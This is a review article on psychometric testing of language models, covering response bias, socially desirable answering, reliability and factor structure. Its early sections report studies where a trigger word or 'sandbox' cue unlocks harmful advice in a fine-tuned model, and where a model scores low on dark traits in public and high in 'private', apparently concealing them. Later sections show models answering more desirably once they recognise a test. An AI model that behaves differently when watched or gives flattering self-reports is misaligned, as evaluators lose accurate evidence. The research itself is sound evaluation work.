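Training on bad advice in a few subjects tends to make a model behave badly in others too, an effect called emergent misalignment. The documents were meant to limit this by teaching the model to associate bad behaviour with the special mode. This partly worked. Without the word in its system prompt, the model gave harmful advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a model that had the same fine-tuning but not the documents. On six broader tests of misbehaviour, the averages were 17% and 41%.

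The researchers also gave the model TRAIT. It scored low on all three dark traits with a plain system prompt, but near the top of the scale when the prompt included the word. Neuroticism and extraversion also rose, agreeableness and conscientiousness fell, and openness hardly changed. So in a model trained to respond to it, one word at least partly produced the low conscientiousness that had been hard to elicit with prompts in 2024.

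This is the conditional state, and the model's behaviour confirms it. When the prompt included the word, the model misbehaved about as much as the comparison model did under the same prompt. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that their method does not remove the harmful behaviour, which the word can still trigger. But a tester who used only the plain prompt would have found low scores on dark traits and reasonably good conduct, and might well have concluded that the disposition was weak under all prompts.

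The link between the word and the misbehaviour seems to come from the fine-tuning, rather than from the model simply playing the part its documents describe. The control models' documents instead described a mode in which the AI turns every conversation to baking or to the Golden Gate Bridge, or a mode that changes nothing. After the same fine-tuning, the word brought out misbehaviour in these models to a similar degree.

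A tester doesn't need to know the exact word to see that something is wrong. The researchers also tried prompts that told the model it was in "quarantine", "sandbox" or "simulation" mode, without using the new word itself:

| Mode named in the system prompt | Harmful advice | Broader misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 17% |
| Sandbox | 38% | 27% |
| Simulation | 43% | 33% |
| Quarantine | 51% | 37% |

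Before the model was fine-tuned on harmful advice, all four prompts gave rates of 0% or 2%, so the cues have this effect only because of what the model learned afterwards.

In versions trained by reinforcement learning, a prompt that negated the mode often still elicited the bad behaviour, though how strongly varied widely between training runs. A model hiding something from observers would have no reason to respond this way. The result is consistent with the behaviour having become attached to the word for the mode more than to the meaning of the sentence around it.

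The experiment shows that a strong disposition can leave no trace in a default score. It is weaker evidence about ordinary assistants, because the researchers introduced the harmful disposition themselves and limited it as they did so. It did not test whether the usual post-training makes an existing disposition conditional. The same recipe also did not work consistently in a 30-billion-parameter model of the same family and gave mixed results in one with 550 billion.

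### Low in public, high in private

The best candidate for concealment comes from *ANCHOR* (Song and Qi, 2026), a project to test AI agents against a simulated user who is persistent and malicious. Ordinary chatbots play this role poorly, so Song and Qi fine-tuned Qwen3-235B, a large model from Alibaba, on 598 examples of how a manipulative or callous person responds to others. They then checked the result with the SD3, which was not in the training examples.

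The researchers gave the questionnaire under two conditions. In the public condition, the model took it in the standard way and reported low scores on the dark traits, especially psychopathy. In the private condition, they told the model that the results were for internal use only and that it could be as honest as possible, and it reported high scores on all three traits. The gap was 1.04 points on the SD3's five-point scale, or 1.8 to 2 times the standard deviation among people, depending on the trait. They also told the original model, without the fine-tuning, to act as someone with dark traits, and it scored high in both conditions.

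Song and Qi infer that the fine-tuned model had internalised deceptive self-presentation and hid its dark traits when observed, as a real malicious person would. The result is what we would expect if the model were concealing its traits. The role-play comparison also shows that prompting a model to act dark doesn't produce the same gap.

But besides removing an observer, the reassurance invited honesty, and many confessions in fiction begin with a promise of confidentiality followed by a request for candour. A model just trained on hundreds of examples of manipulative people could respond by speaking as one of them. If so, the model answers as the ordinary assistant in the public condition and as the character in the private one, and neither set of answers is a truer report than the other. The role-play comparison can't rule this out, because its prompt specified the character in both conditions.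 A better comparison would test the original model in both conditions without giving it a role.

Popa and colleagues' results nearly supply half of that comparison. Their neutral instructions also promised that the answers were private and that nobody would judge them, yet psychopathy scores were still near zero in most of the seven models. A promise of privacy is evidently not enough to make a typical assistant score high on psychopathy, so the fine-tuning must have mattered in Song and Qi's case. But it would matter whether it gave the model something to hide or a character that a prompt could evoke. Popa and colleagues also found that dark-trait scores dropped under job-application prompts, which is a gap in the same direction in models that nobody had fine-tuned to be devious.

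The low public scores may also have arisen because Song and Qi's model still answered questionnaires as the original Qwen did, not because it was concealing dark traits. It had been trained to manipulate people, but not on questionnaire answers. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* fine-tuned models on answers to three questionnaires about dark traits. The version trained on all three traits scored 3.99 for Machiavellianism, 3.76 for narcissism and 3.57 for psychopathy on the SD3, which shares no items with those questionnaires. If this explanation is right, the private prompt would have disrupted the way Song and Qi's model had kept answering from the original Qwen.

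To narrow this down, researchers could promise the model privacy without mentioning honesty in one test, and ask for honesty without promising privacy in another. In a third, they could adapt the negated prompts from O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, keeping the wording of the reassurance but reversing its meaning by telling the model that the results are *not* for internal use only. If the scores stayed high, the words would be acting as a cue. If the scores fell, and rose again when researchers promised privacy in other words, concealment would become much more likely, particularly if the model also behaved differently in other tasks when there were signs it was being watched.

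## Whether a low score reflects a trait or a habit of answering

A low score may also have nothing to do with the trait. When o4-mini followed a policy of answering "1" throughout, its ratings didn't depend on the content of the items. On forward-keyed items, the same policy would have made it look unkind and untidy as well as calm.

Psychologists call a tendency like this response bias, meaning that the respondent leans toward one end of the scale whatever the item says. The best-known form is acquiescence, or yea-saying. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that the effect is around 10% in human surveys. Socially desirable answering is different because it depends on what would look good, and therefore on the content of the item.

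Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) argue in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* that response bias accounts for most of the variation in models' personality scores. They start from an equation for a single answer.

### Splitting an answer into trait and bias

The answer of respondent $i$ to item $j$ is

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

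where $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ is the respondent's level of the trait, $b_i$ is their response bias and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The key $k_j$ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. On a five-point scale, an unbiased respondent with a neuroticism of 2 will answer about 2 to "I worry about things" and about 4 to "I keep my cool". Bias moves both answers in the same direction.

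A model with an average trait level of 3 and a bias of −1 answers 2 to every item, because its trait term is always zero. On an all-forward questionnaire it scores 2. If half the items are reverse-keyed, the scorer flips those answers from 2 to 4, and the score is 3. With the invented norms used earlier (a mean of 2.9 and a standard deviation of 0.75), the same answers put the model at about the 12th percentile on the all-forward questionnaire and the 55th on the half-reversed one.

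More generally, if a share $p$ of the items is reverse-keyed, the expected score is

$$S = \theta + (1 - 2p)\,b$$

An all-forward scale passes on the whole of the bias, and a balanced scale cancels it.

A researcher who has both kinds of item can separate the two parts. Averaging over many items removes most of the noise, so the mean raw answers to forward and reverse items are approximately

$$\bar{R}_f = \theta + b \qquad\qquad \bar{R}_r = 2m - \theta + b$$

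Subtracting one from the other eliminates the bias, and adding them eliminates the trait:

$$\hat{\theta} = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{R}_f - \bar{R}_r) \qquad\qquad \hat{b} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{R}_f + \bar{R}_r) - m$$

Here are three invented respondents who would all score 2 or less on an all-forward scale:

| Forward mean | Reverse mean | Estimated trait | Estimated bias | Score on a balanced scale |
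|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 |
| 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 | 2.0 |

The same equations give a test for a whole group of respondents. If people differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward means will have low reverse means. If they differ mainly in bias, both means will rise and fall together. The covariance between them is

$$\begin{aligned}\text{Cov}(\bar{R}_f, \bar{R}_r) &= \text{Cov}(\theta + b,\; b - \theta)\\ &= \sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2 + \text{Cov}(\theta, b) - \text{Cov}(b, \theta)\\ &= \sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2\end{aligned}$$

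A positive correlation therefore means that bias varies more than the trait does, and a negative one means the opposite. If trait and bias are also independent, both means have the variance $\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2$, and the correlation $\rho$ converts directly into the share of the variance that is due to bias:

$$\pi_b = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2} = \frac{1 + \rho}{2}$$

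### The study of 56 models

Meyer and colleagues gave the IPIP-NEO-300, a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, to 56 assistants and compared them with 20,993 people from Johnson's archive. Forty-six were open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The other ten were proprietary and available in April 2026, including three versions of Claude and three of GPT-5.4. The researchers sent every item in a fresh conversation at temperature zero and told the model to respond only with one of the permitted answers. Each model counted as one respondent.

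The neuroticism scale has 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed items. Among people, the correlation between the two means was −.82, so those who agreed that they worry tended to disagree that they keep their cool. Among models it was +.68. The other traits gave the same contrast:

| Correlation of forward and reverse means | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
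|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 models | +.73 | +.64 | +.81 | +.61 | +.68 |
| 51 models, without those that gave one answer to every item | +.63 | +.57 | +.74 | +.55 | +.59 |
| 20,993 people | −.73 | −.74 | −.75 | −.69 | −.82 |

Bias accounts for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of the variation between people. Leaving out the five models that gave the same rating 300 times lowers the figure for models only to about 78–87%.

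One objection is that models may just misread negated sentences, since many reverse-keyed items contain "not" or "never". Meyer and colleagues checked this by recalculating the correlations without the negated reverse items, and the correlations hardly changed.

Larger open models were slightly less biased than smaller ones, but the relationship wasn't significant for any trait. The proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, significantly so for agreeableness and neuroticism. The proprietary models' bias was about the same as the median individual's for agreeableness and conscientiousness, roughly double for openness and extraversion, and in between for neuroticism. Meyer and colleagues nevertheless place even the most capable models outside the human range, because they also compare them with the average of human respondents, in which individual quirks mostly cancel out. They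 argue that this is fairer because models at temperature zero have no random variation either. But the comparison with individuals is the better test of whether one model's neuroticism score is as trustworthy as one person's, and the best models don't do badly on it.

Some models were also biased toward high ratings and others toward low ones. Meyer and colleagues take this as evidence against post-training as the cause, since a trained habit of pleasing the user should make models lean toward agreement. The argument is reasonable against that common habit but weaker against post-training in general, because the 56 models came from many developers, whose methods might push in different directions. The study included no base models, so it can't settle whether post-training causes the biases.

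### Differences between models and distance from people

The 81–90% figure describes how models differ from each other. It doesn't measure how far the average model is from the average person, because a correlation doesn't depend on the means.

Suppose ten assistants all have a neuroticism of exactly 1.5, and their biases range from −0.5 to +0.5. Their forward means will run from 1 to 2 and their reverse means from 4 to 5, with a correlation of +1. Bias explains 100% of the variation, yet all ten assistants are calm. If post-training pushed all models toward the same calm manner, the trait would vary less between them and bias would explain a larger share of the variation. A high share is therefore compatible with training having removed a neurotic disposition.

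The estimated trait levels are more informative here. Meyer and colleagues report that the models cluster near the midpoint of the scale for every trait. For neuroticism, the midpoint is close to the human average (3.07 on the BFI-2, in the norms that Bodroža and colleagues used), so the panel as a whole is not especially calm. However, the panel consists mostly of small open models, and the median size of the open models was 7.5 billion parameters. In addition, the five models that gave the same answer to every item have an estimated trait level of exactly 3 only because of how the estimate is calculated.

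Larger models answer balanced questionnaires differently from small ones. In *ActTraitBench*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the BFI-2, in which half the items of each scale are reverse-keyed. They also scored the models' decisions in short scenarios for the same traits. The smallest Qwen model they discuss, with 1.7 billion parameters, stayed near the midpoint on both measures. GLM-5, a much larger model, reported a neuroticism 2.31 points lower than its decisions implied. Both measures run from 1 to 5, so its self-reported score was at most 2.69, which is at least 0.4 standard deviations below the human mean in Bodroža and colleagues' norms. A constant bias can't explain that score, because it cancels out on the BFI-2.

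The same reasoning applies to the seven older models that Bodroža and colleagues tested on the BFI-2. These models scored modestly below the human mean, but an unbalanced set of items did not cause the gaps.

Another check is to compare two traits on the same questionnaire. A tendency to give low ratings lowers every forward-keyed score, so it would make a model look both calm and careless. To score low on neuroticism and high on conscientiousness on forward-keyed items, a model has to give a low rating to "I worry about things" and a high one to "I am always prepared", and a general tendency toward low or high ratings would not produce both.

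Shao and colleagues found a combination of this kind. Their nine models exceeded the human reference sample on agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect, and the standardised gaps were largest for conscientiousness and emotional stability. They used the IPIP's 50-item questionnaire, where eight of the ten emotional-stability items are reverse-keyed but only four of the ten conscientiousness items. By the formula for $S$, a bias of −1 would raise emotional stability by 0.6 and lower conscientiousness by 0.2. Nay-saying could therefore account for some of the models' apparent calm, but it would have worked against their high conscientiousness. (The unanswered items add some uncertainty, because they change the balance of forward and reverse items behind each score.)

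Response bias is a poor explanation for the low neuroticism of capable models on balanced tests. But the models may still not have the trait level they report. Socially desirable answering depends on an item's content, so it moves answers to forward- and reverse-scored items in opposite directions, as a trait does. Meyer and colleagues point out that their method counts it as part of the trait.

The method also counts a preference for extreme answers as part of the trait. If one model rates worry 1 and calm 5 while another rates them 2 and 4, their estimated neuroticism differs by one point, even if the second model just avoids the ends of the scale. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that their equation leaves out such habits, which researchers could separate from the trait only with more elaborate questionnaires.

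### Dark traits and one-sided scales

Dark-trait questionnaires are much more exposed to habits of answering. Only five of the SD3's 27 items are reverse-keyed, according to *Short Dark Triad Personality Test (SD3)*, Millisecond's guide to a computerised version. Three of these are on the narcissism scale, two on the psychopathy scale and none on the Machiavellianism scale. The table below shows how a respondent who answers 2 to every item would score against the human norms that Bodroža and colleagues used.

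| Scale | Reverse-keyed items | Share of the bias that reaches the score | Score if every answer is 2 | Distance from the human mean, in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism (SD3) | 0 of 9 | all | 2.00 | −2.02 |
| Psychopathy (SD3) | 2 of 9 | five-ninths | 2.44 | +0.45 |
| Narcissism (SD3) | 3 of 9 | one-third | 2.67 | −0.29 |
| Negative emotionality (BFI-2) | 6 of 12 | none | 3.00 | −0.08 |

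A respondent who mildly disagrees with every item, whatever it says, will appear remarkably un-Machiavellian without being either high or low in dark traits. The clearest low scores in Bodroža and colleagues' results were also for Machiavellianism. GPT-4o scored 2.28 on that scale and 2.72 for narcissism, close to what flat disagreement produces. But its psychopathy score of 1.89 is more than half a point lower than flat disagreement would give, so the model must have been responding to the content of at least some items. A habit of disagreeing may have made its Machiavellianism look lower than it is, but can't account for the whole profile.

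Yea-saying, the tendency to agree with items regardless of content, could explain Mixtral's odd combination of high agreeableness and high Machiavellianism. It would raise the score on the Machiavellianism scale, where agreeing with any item counts toward the trait, but not on the BFI-2 agreeableness scale, where half the items are reverse-scored and the effects cancel out. This is only a possibility, since the published averages don't show how Mixtral answered individual items.

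It might also explain why early models appeared to have dark traits. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave the IPIP's 50-item questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 and compared the answers with those of 1,015,342 people. They calculated an "agree bias", the mean score on forward items minus the mean score on reverse items after flipping. In the notation used above this is

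$$a = \bar{R}_f - (6 - \bar{R}_r) = 2\hat{b}$$

so it is exactly twice the bias that Meyer and colleagues estimate. The human average was close to zero. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had an agree bias of about 1.5, far outside the usual human range. GPT-4's was 0.6, higher than 89% of people's but not significantly different from them.

Li and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored 3.26 and 3.19 for Machiavellianism, above a human mean of 2.96. If the models were as biased on the SD3 as on the IPIP questionnaire, yea-saying added 0.75 and 0.3 points to those scores. Without it they would be about 2.5 and 2.9, both below the human mean. That assumption may not hold, because Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias is less stable between different kinds of questionnaire than within one. Still, the finding of dark traits in early models rests partly on a scale where respondents can score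 high either by being manipulative or by tending to agree with any statement.

The SD3's successor, the Short Dark Tetrad (SD4), adds sadism as a fourth trait and is even more one-sided, with only forward-keyed items. *An Examination of the Role of Inverted Dark Tetrad Items* reports on a balanced version tested on 500 people. The researchers wanted reverse-keyed items partly because people find them easier to agree with, so these items can distinguish between respondents who reject every dark statement. The balanced narcissism scale did give more reliable scores at the very low end, but for psychopathy most of the improvement was at high levels.

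Balancing a scale can change what it measures, though. One of the new reverse-keyed psychopathy items was "Self-discipline is one of my big strengths." Scores on these items, coded for psychopathy, correlated at −.70 with conscientiousness. A language model that describes itself as organised would therefore get a lower psychopathy score on the balanced version, whether or not it is callous. The researchers defend the items by arguing that low conscientiousness is part of psychopathy, which is true of the human trait. But items about planning do little to show whether training removed callousness from a model.

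### Why agreement among items proves little

Researchers usually defend a questionnaire by reporting a high Cronbach's alpha, which measures agreement among items. Alpha can be high because the items measure the same trait or because respondents share a habit of answering. Let $\sigma_\theta^2$ be the variance due to the trait and $\sigma_b^2$ the variance due to the habit. After the scorer flips the reverse-keyed answers, the covariance of two items is $\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2$ if they have the same keying and $\sigma_\theta^2 - \sigma_b^2$ if they have opposite keying. On a scale with only forward-keyed items, every pair has the same keying, so the habit makes the scale look more coherent.

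For neuroticism, the trait and bias shares of variance among the 56 models are 0.16 and 0.84. If we use these as the variances and add a noise variance of 0.6 (an invented figure), two items with the same keying correlate at .63 and two with opposite keying at −.43. Ten forward-keyed items then have an alpha of .94. With five forward-keyed and five reverse-keyed items, the average correlation between items falls to .04 and alpha to .30, even though the respondents and their answering habits are the same.

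Meyer and colleagues found this pattern in practice. The property that matters is response orthogonality, their term for the proportion of items on which trait and bias favor opposite answers. They examined it across 29 instruments: the five IPIP-NEO scales and 24 measures of risk-taking, which included questionnaires and choices between gambles. In a gambling task, bias is a preference for one label or position, such as always choosing option B. The task is balanced if B is the risky choice about half the time.

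Among models, instruments with a larger share of reverse-keyed items had lower average correlations between items (r = −.95). On instruments that were entirely or almost entirely forward-keyed, alpha ranged from .85 to .96, which most researchers would accept without question. On balanced instruments, the average correlation between items was near zero, and on one task alpha fell to −.52. Among people, the relationship was much weaker (r = −.41), and balanced instruments were still internally consistent.

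The result persisted through most attempts to eliminate it. The researchers varied whether the model saw the preceding items, whether they read its written answer or its internal probabilities, and which end of the scale came first. The correlation stayed between −.83 and −.95 in the ten conditions they ran. Small and large open models gave nearly the same result.

High alphas are not always artefacts. The IPIP-NEO scales that Serapio-García and colleagues used are nearly balanced, so a constant bias can't have produced their high alphas. Their models played characters with different personalities, whereas Meyer and colleagues tested each model once in its default state, where traits apparently varied much less. The two studies measured different things, and the second is closer to what people mean when they ask about a model's own personality.

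Scores can also depend on which half of the items a researcher uses. Meyer and colleagues computed each model's profile twice, from forward items only and from reverse items only. The average human respondent's two profiles nearly matched, with a mean absolute bias of 0.09. The models' bias ranged from 0.15 to 0.99, with a mean of 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.48 for open ones. A nay-saying model, for example, could appear free of neuroticism on the forward items and neurotic on the reverse items.

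One easy remedy, untested when it was proposed, is to reverse the labels of the response scale on half the items, so that 5 means "very inaccurate" on some and "very accurate" on others. Reversing the labels on all the items doesn't work, because a habit of answering would still shift every item's score in the same direction.

### Repeating the test

A model's score is hardly worth explaining if its answers change every week. Bodroža and colleagues tested each model twice, five days apart, and found mixed results. They compared each model's ratings item by item on 21 scales, using an intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and near 0 for none. They required a value above .50 with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

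| Model | Scales that met the standard, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 16 |
| GPT-3.5 | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 6 |
| Gemini | 5 |

Stability also varied between scales within a single model. GPT-4's coefficient was .99 for psychopathy and zero for negative emotionality. Bodroža and colleagues told the models to pretend to be human, so some of this variation may come from the model answering as a different person each time.

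Other evidence on stability is hard to reconcile. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reports that agreement is nearly perfect at temperature zero, and that GPT-3.5's Big Five scores stayed stable for about four months and across two versions of the model. But *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* cites research in which retest coefficients often fell below .70 even at temperature zero. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) explains that answers can vary at temperature zero because tiny rounding differences between runs can change which answer is most probable, and because developers sometimes update a model without announcing it. How much this matters probably depends on the model. One that assigns a rating of 1 a much higher probability than any other will keep giving it, while one that assigns 2 and 3 nearly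 equal probabilities may switch.

Retesting can also use different forms of the same questionnaire. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a 2023 study by Coda-Forno and colleagues, who gave 12 models alternate versions of an anxiety questionnaire and shuffled the answer options. Reliability was acceptable for six of the models.

Although instability can discredit a score, even perfect stability wouldn't show that the score reflects a trait. A model that answered 2 to every item today and again next week would be perfectly stable. In Bodroža and colleagues' data, GPT-3 and Mixtral each gave a single rating to all seven items on public self-consciousness on both occasions, so the intraclass correlation was undefined because there was no variation to analyse. Meyer and colleagues showed that response biases are themselves stable in direction and size.

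### Whether the five traits appear in models' answers

The Big Five rest on a statistical pattern in human answers. People who say they worry also tend to say they get upset easily, while their answers about tidiness follow a different pattern. Factor analysis looks for such groups of items and gives each item a loading on each factor, which for standardised scores works like a correlation between the item and the trait. In a good questionnaire, worry items load strongly on neuroticism and barely on anything else, and reverse-keyed items load with the opposite sign. *Position* (2025), which calls for tests designed for AI, stresses that psychologists estimated these loadings from human data. If a model's answers are structured differently, adding up the "neuroticism items" may not measure neuroticism.

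Sühr and colleagues tested whether the answers of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 to the BFI-2 fall into the same five groups of items as people's answers do. Factor analysis needs many respondents who differ from each other, so they created variation by assigning personas, such as someone who loves to hike, or by fixing the model's first answer. They collected 100 completed questionnaires from each model in each of three settings. None of the models reproduced the human pattern. GPT-4 tended somewhat to treat forward and reverse items as opposites, but GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so very little. In one setting, Llama 2's answers reduced to two components, compared with five for people.

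Later results were more favourable. Serapio-García and colleagues ran an exploratory factor analysis on the 13 models whose data were suitable. For Google's Flan-PaLM 540B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, more than 72% of the IPIP-NEO items loaded on the same factor as they do in people. The researchers describe this as imperfect but relatively strong, and urge great caution. The improvement could come from more capable models, a longer questionnaire or personas that differed more in personality.

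Both studies relied mainly on models playing characters rather than answering as themselves. Sühr and colleagues also tried the BFI-2 with no persona and no fixed first answer, but the models' answers varied too little for a factor analysis, even at higher temperatures. Meyer and colleagues got more variation by treating each model as a separate respondent, but 56 models are few for an analysis of 300 items, and most of the variation between them was response bias.

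## How scores change with the way the question is asked

A balanced questionnaire cancels response bias but not socially desirable answering, because a respondent who wants to look good denies worrying and claims to be relaxed, just as a calm respondent does.

The equation for a single answer shows the problem. Let $s_j$ be +1 if agreeing with item $j$ looks good and −1 if it looks bad, and let $d_i$ be the strength of respondent $i$'s pull toward the answer that looks good:

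$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + d_i s_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

On a neuroticism scale, agreeing with forward-keyed items looks bad and agreeing with reverse-keyed items looks good, so $s_j = -k_j$. Substituting this gives

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j\big((\theta_i - d_i) - m\big) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

The trait and the pull now appear only as the difference $\theta_i - d_i$. A respondent with a neuroticism of 3 and a pull of 1 answers exactly like a candid respondent with a neuroticism of 2, and adding more items of the same kind won't tell them apart.

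Researchers can get around this by varying the circumstances of the test and checking whether the score changes, assuming that circumstances affect $d$ but not $\theta$. They can also make respondents choose between two statements that look equally good, so that the pull cancels out.

### Recognising a personality test

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, changed the circumstances. They gave eight models a 100-statement IPIP questionnaire and varied how many statements appeared in each prompt, starting a fresh conversation every time. A model that sees one statement has little reason to think it is taking a test, while 20 make it fairly obvious. GPT-4's scores moved toward the desirable end on all five traits:

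| | One statement per prompt | Twenty statements per prompt | Change in human SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

The other models shifted in the same direction. When prompts contained ten statements instead of one, scores changed by an average of 1.06 human standard deviations for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.48 for GPT-3.5 and 0.18 for Llama 2. Among these models, all now old, the newer and larger ones shifted more.

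Given five randomly chosen statements, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5. A longer prompt might change answers for other reasons, so the researchers also told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five survey. This had about the same effect on its answers as showing it five statements at once, even when the prompt contained only one. Recognizing the survey therefore seems to affect the answers, apart from any effect of prompt length.

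Rewording the statements left the shift about the same size, so the models were probably not just reciting memorised answers to a famous questionnaire. Shuffling the statements had little effect, and the shift appeared at temperatures from 0 to 1.2.

Reversing the items changed the size of the shift. GPT-4's scores shifted by an average of 0.76 points on a version with only forward-keyed statements and 0.37 on a version with only reverse-keyed statements, which used negations. A growing tendency to agree would raise one of these figures and lower the other by the same amount, so their average, about 0.57 points or 0.85 human standard deviations, estimates the part of the shift that depends on content. This assumes that every trait moved in the desirable direction on both versions and that the negated statements measured the traits as well as the originals did. The tendency to agree may have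 contributed to the shift, but most of the shift remains without it.

GPT-4's scores for single statements were fairly close to 3, the middle of the scale, on every trait. Its neuroticism score of 2.87, though close to the human average, may therefore not be a real level that it hid when it received more statements. A model that receives "I worry about things" with no context may choose the middle option because it has no basis for choosing another. In that case, the extra statements would have moved GPT-4 from a non-committal answer to a committed one, and neither score would be more honest than the other.

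In the 56-model study, Meyer and colleagues sent every item in a fresh conversation and found trait levels clustered near the midpoint. Presenting the items this way may account for part of that clustering. Shao and colleagues also sent items separately, but their system prompt stated the rules of the test, and their models scored as calm.

*Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026) later found similar shifts on health questionnaires. O'Malley asked four OpenAI models to answer as a random member of the public, first one question at a time and then with the whole questionnaire in view. On the GAD-7, a seven-question anxiety screen scored from 0 to 21, the models' average scores ranged from 13.0 to 15.8 when they saw the questions separately and from 7.6 to 10.1 when they saw the whole questionnaire. Depression scores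 also fell, and reported lifestyles became healthier. Scores moved significantly in the desirable direction in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and questionnaire. In one combination they moved the other way, with GPT-4o mini reporting more drinking when it saw all the alcohol questions together.

O'Malley points out that recognition is only one possible cause. The fuller prompt might also push the model toward a clinical style of writing, or its mixture of questions might make the tone more even. Answering in the middle of the scale could explain some of the high anxiety scores for separate questions, but probably not the alcohol scores, which ranged from 2.5 to 13.1 on a scale that runs to 40. The scores also describe an imagined person. Even the lower anxiety scores were more than twice the average in the German population sample that O'Malley used for reference, so the models were not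 portraying a healthy person.

Khadangi and colleagues found the same contrast in newer chatbots, though not in all of them. In one of its reasoning modes, ChatGPT reached the maximum score on a worry questionnaire when asked one question at a time, but scored close to the minimum when given the whole questionnaire at once. Grok's scores also often fell. Gemini still reported severe worry and anxiety when given the full questionnaire, often even after identifying the test.

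### A reason to look good

Popa and colleagues gave their seven models the same TRAIT scenarios with several different explanations for the assessment. Two of these gave the model a reason to make a good impression. In one, it was applying to work at a leading psychological treatment centre, and in the other, a court was judging whether it was ready to return to society. Neither prompt told the model to look good, so it had to infer which answers would help.

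In the job setting used by Popa and colleagues, Machiavellianism and narcissism scores fell in most models, and psychopathy scores fell in all seven. The court setting had smaller effects, and psychopathy rose in DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemma 3. The models responded less to hints that a bad impression might help them, such as a leadership post that involved harming employees. Machiavellianism and narcissism usually rose in that setting, but psychopathy often barely changed or fell. The researchers got large increases only when they told the models outright to look ruthless or impaired.

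The default answers resemble the faked-good ones more closely for some traits than for others. For psychopathy, most models already scored near zero under neutral instructions, so the two profiles are almost the same. For Machiavellianism, the default scores were moderate, so they could fall further. Mistral Large 3 is an exception on psychopathy because its default score was fairly high and dropped substantially in both settings.

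We would expect the two profiles to match if models always answer as though someone were assessing them. But we would also expect a match from a respondent with no psychopathic leanings, who has nothing to hide from an employer. In the equation, a constant high $d$ and a low $\theta$ produce the same scores. Changing the prompt can reveal socially desirable answering only if it changes the score, and a score already at the minimum can't go lower.

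The paper's significance measure needs care for the same reason. For each model and trait, let $n_{01}$ be the number of scenarios where the answer changed from low-trait to high-trait, and $n_{10}$ the number where it changed the other way. Popa and colleagues' index of direction simplifies to

$$Q_M = \frac{n_{01} - n_{10}}{n_{01} + n_{10} + 1}$$

If only nine of 1,000 answers change and all of them fall, the index is −0.9, close to its minimum of −1. The index measures how consistently the answers moved in one direction, so a reader needs the percentage scores to see how far they moved.

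Even a clear drop in Machiavellianism may not mean that the model is trying to impress anyone. TRAIT questions are requests for recommendations, so a prompt about a treatment centre could make caring recommendations seem more fitting, whether or not someone is evaluating the model. A useful control would describe the same workplace without an assessment. If the scores fell just as much, the setting would be enough to explain the drop.

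### Choosing between equally flattering statements

On forced-choice questionnaires, respondents compare statements instead of rating each one from 1 to 5. For example, they might decide whether "I worry about things" or "I leave my belongings around" describes them better. Neither statement is flattering, so respondents who want to look good have little reason to pick one over the other.

*Decoding LLM Personality Measurement* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared a forced-choice questionnaire with a rating scale and found that forced choice separated the models better and depended less on temperature. These are advantages, but they don't show that the answers were more candid. If one statement in a pair looks better than the other, a model can still pick it for that reason.

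Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, therefore matched the statements for desirability. They built and tested their questionnaire in four steps:

1. They asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate how desirable each of 98 IPIP statements would be in an adult, on a scale from 1 to 9, and checked the ratings against human norms.
2. An optimisation program selected 30 pairs, each containing statements about two different traits. The desirability ratings within a pair differed by 0.03 on average and never by more than 0.18.
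3. Nine models answered as 50 invented people with known Big Five profiles, once under instructions to be honest and once under instructions to make the best possible impression. They rated the 60 statements individually and also compared them in pairs.
4. A statistical model converted both kinds of answer into trait scores on a common scale.

The last step is necessary because simply counting choices doesn't work. Every pair has one winner, so a respondent who gains a point on one trait must lose it on another, and everybody ends up with the same total. Okada and colleagues' model instead treats each comparison as a difference in how well two statements fit. If $\mu_L$ and $\mu_R$ are the fit of the left and right statements, the answer depends on

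$$\eta = \frac{\mu_R - \mu_L}{\sqrt{2}}$$

A pull toward desirable answers raises $\mu_L$ and $\mu_R$ equally when the statements are equally desirable, and so disappears from the difference.

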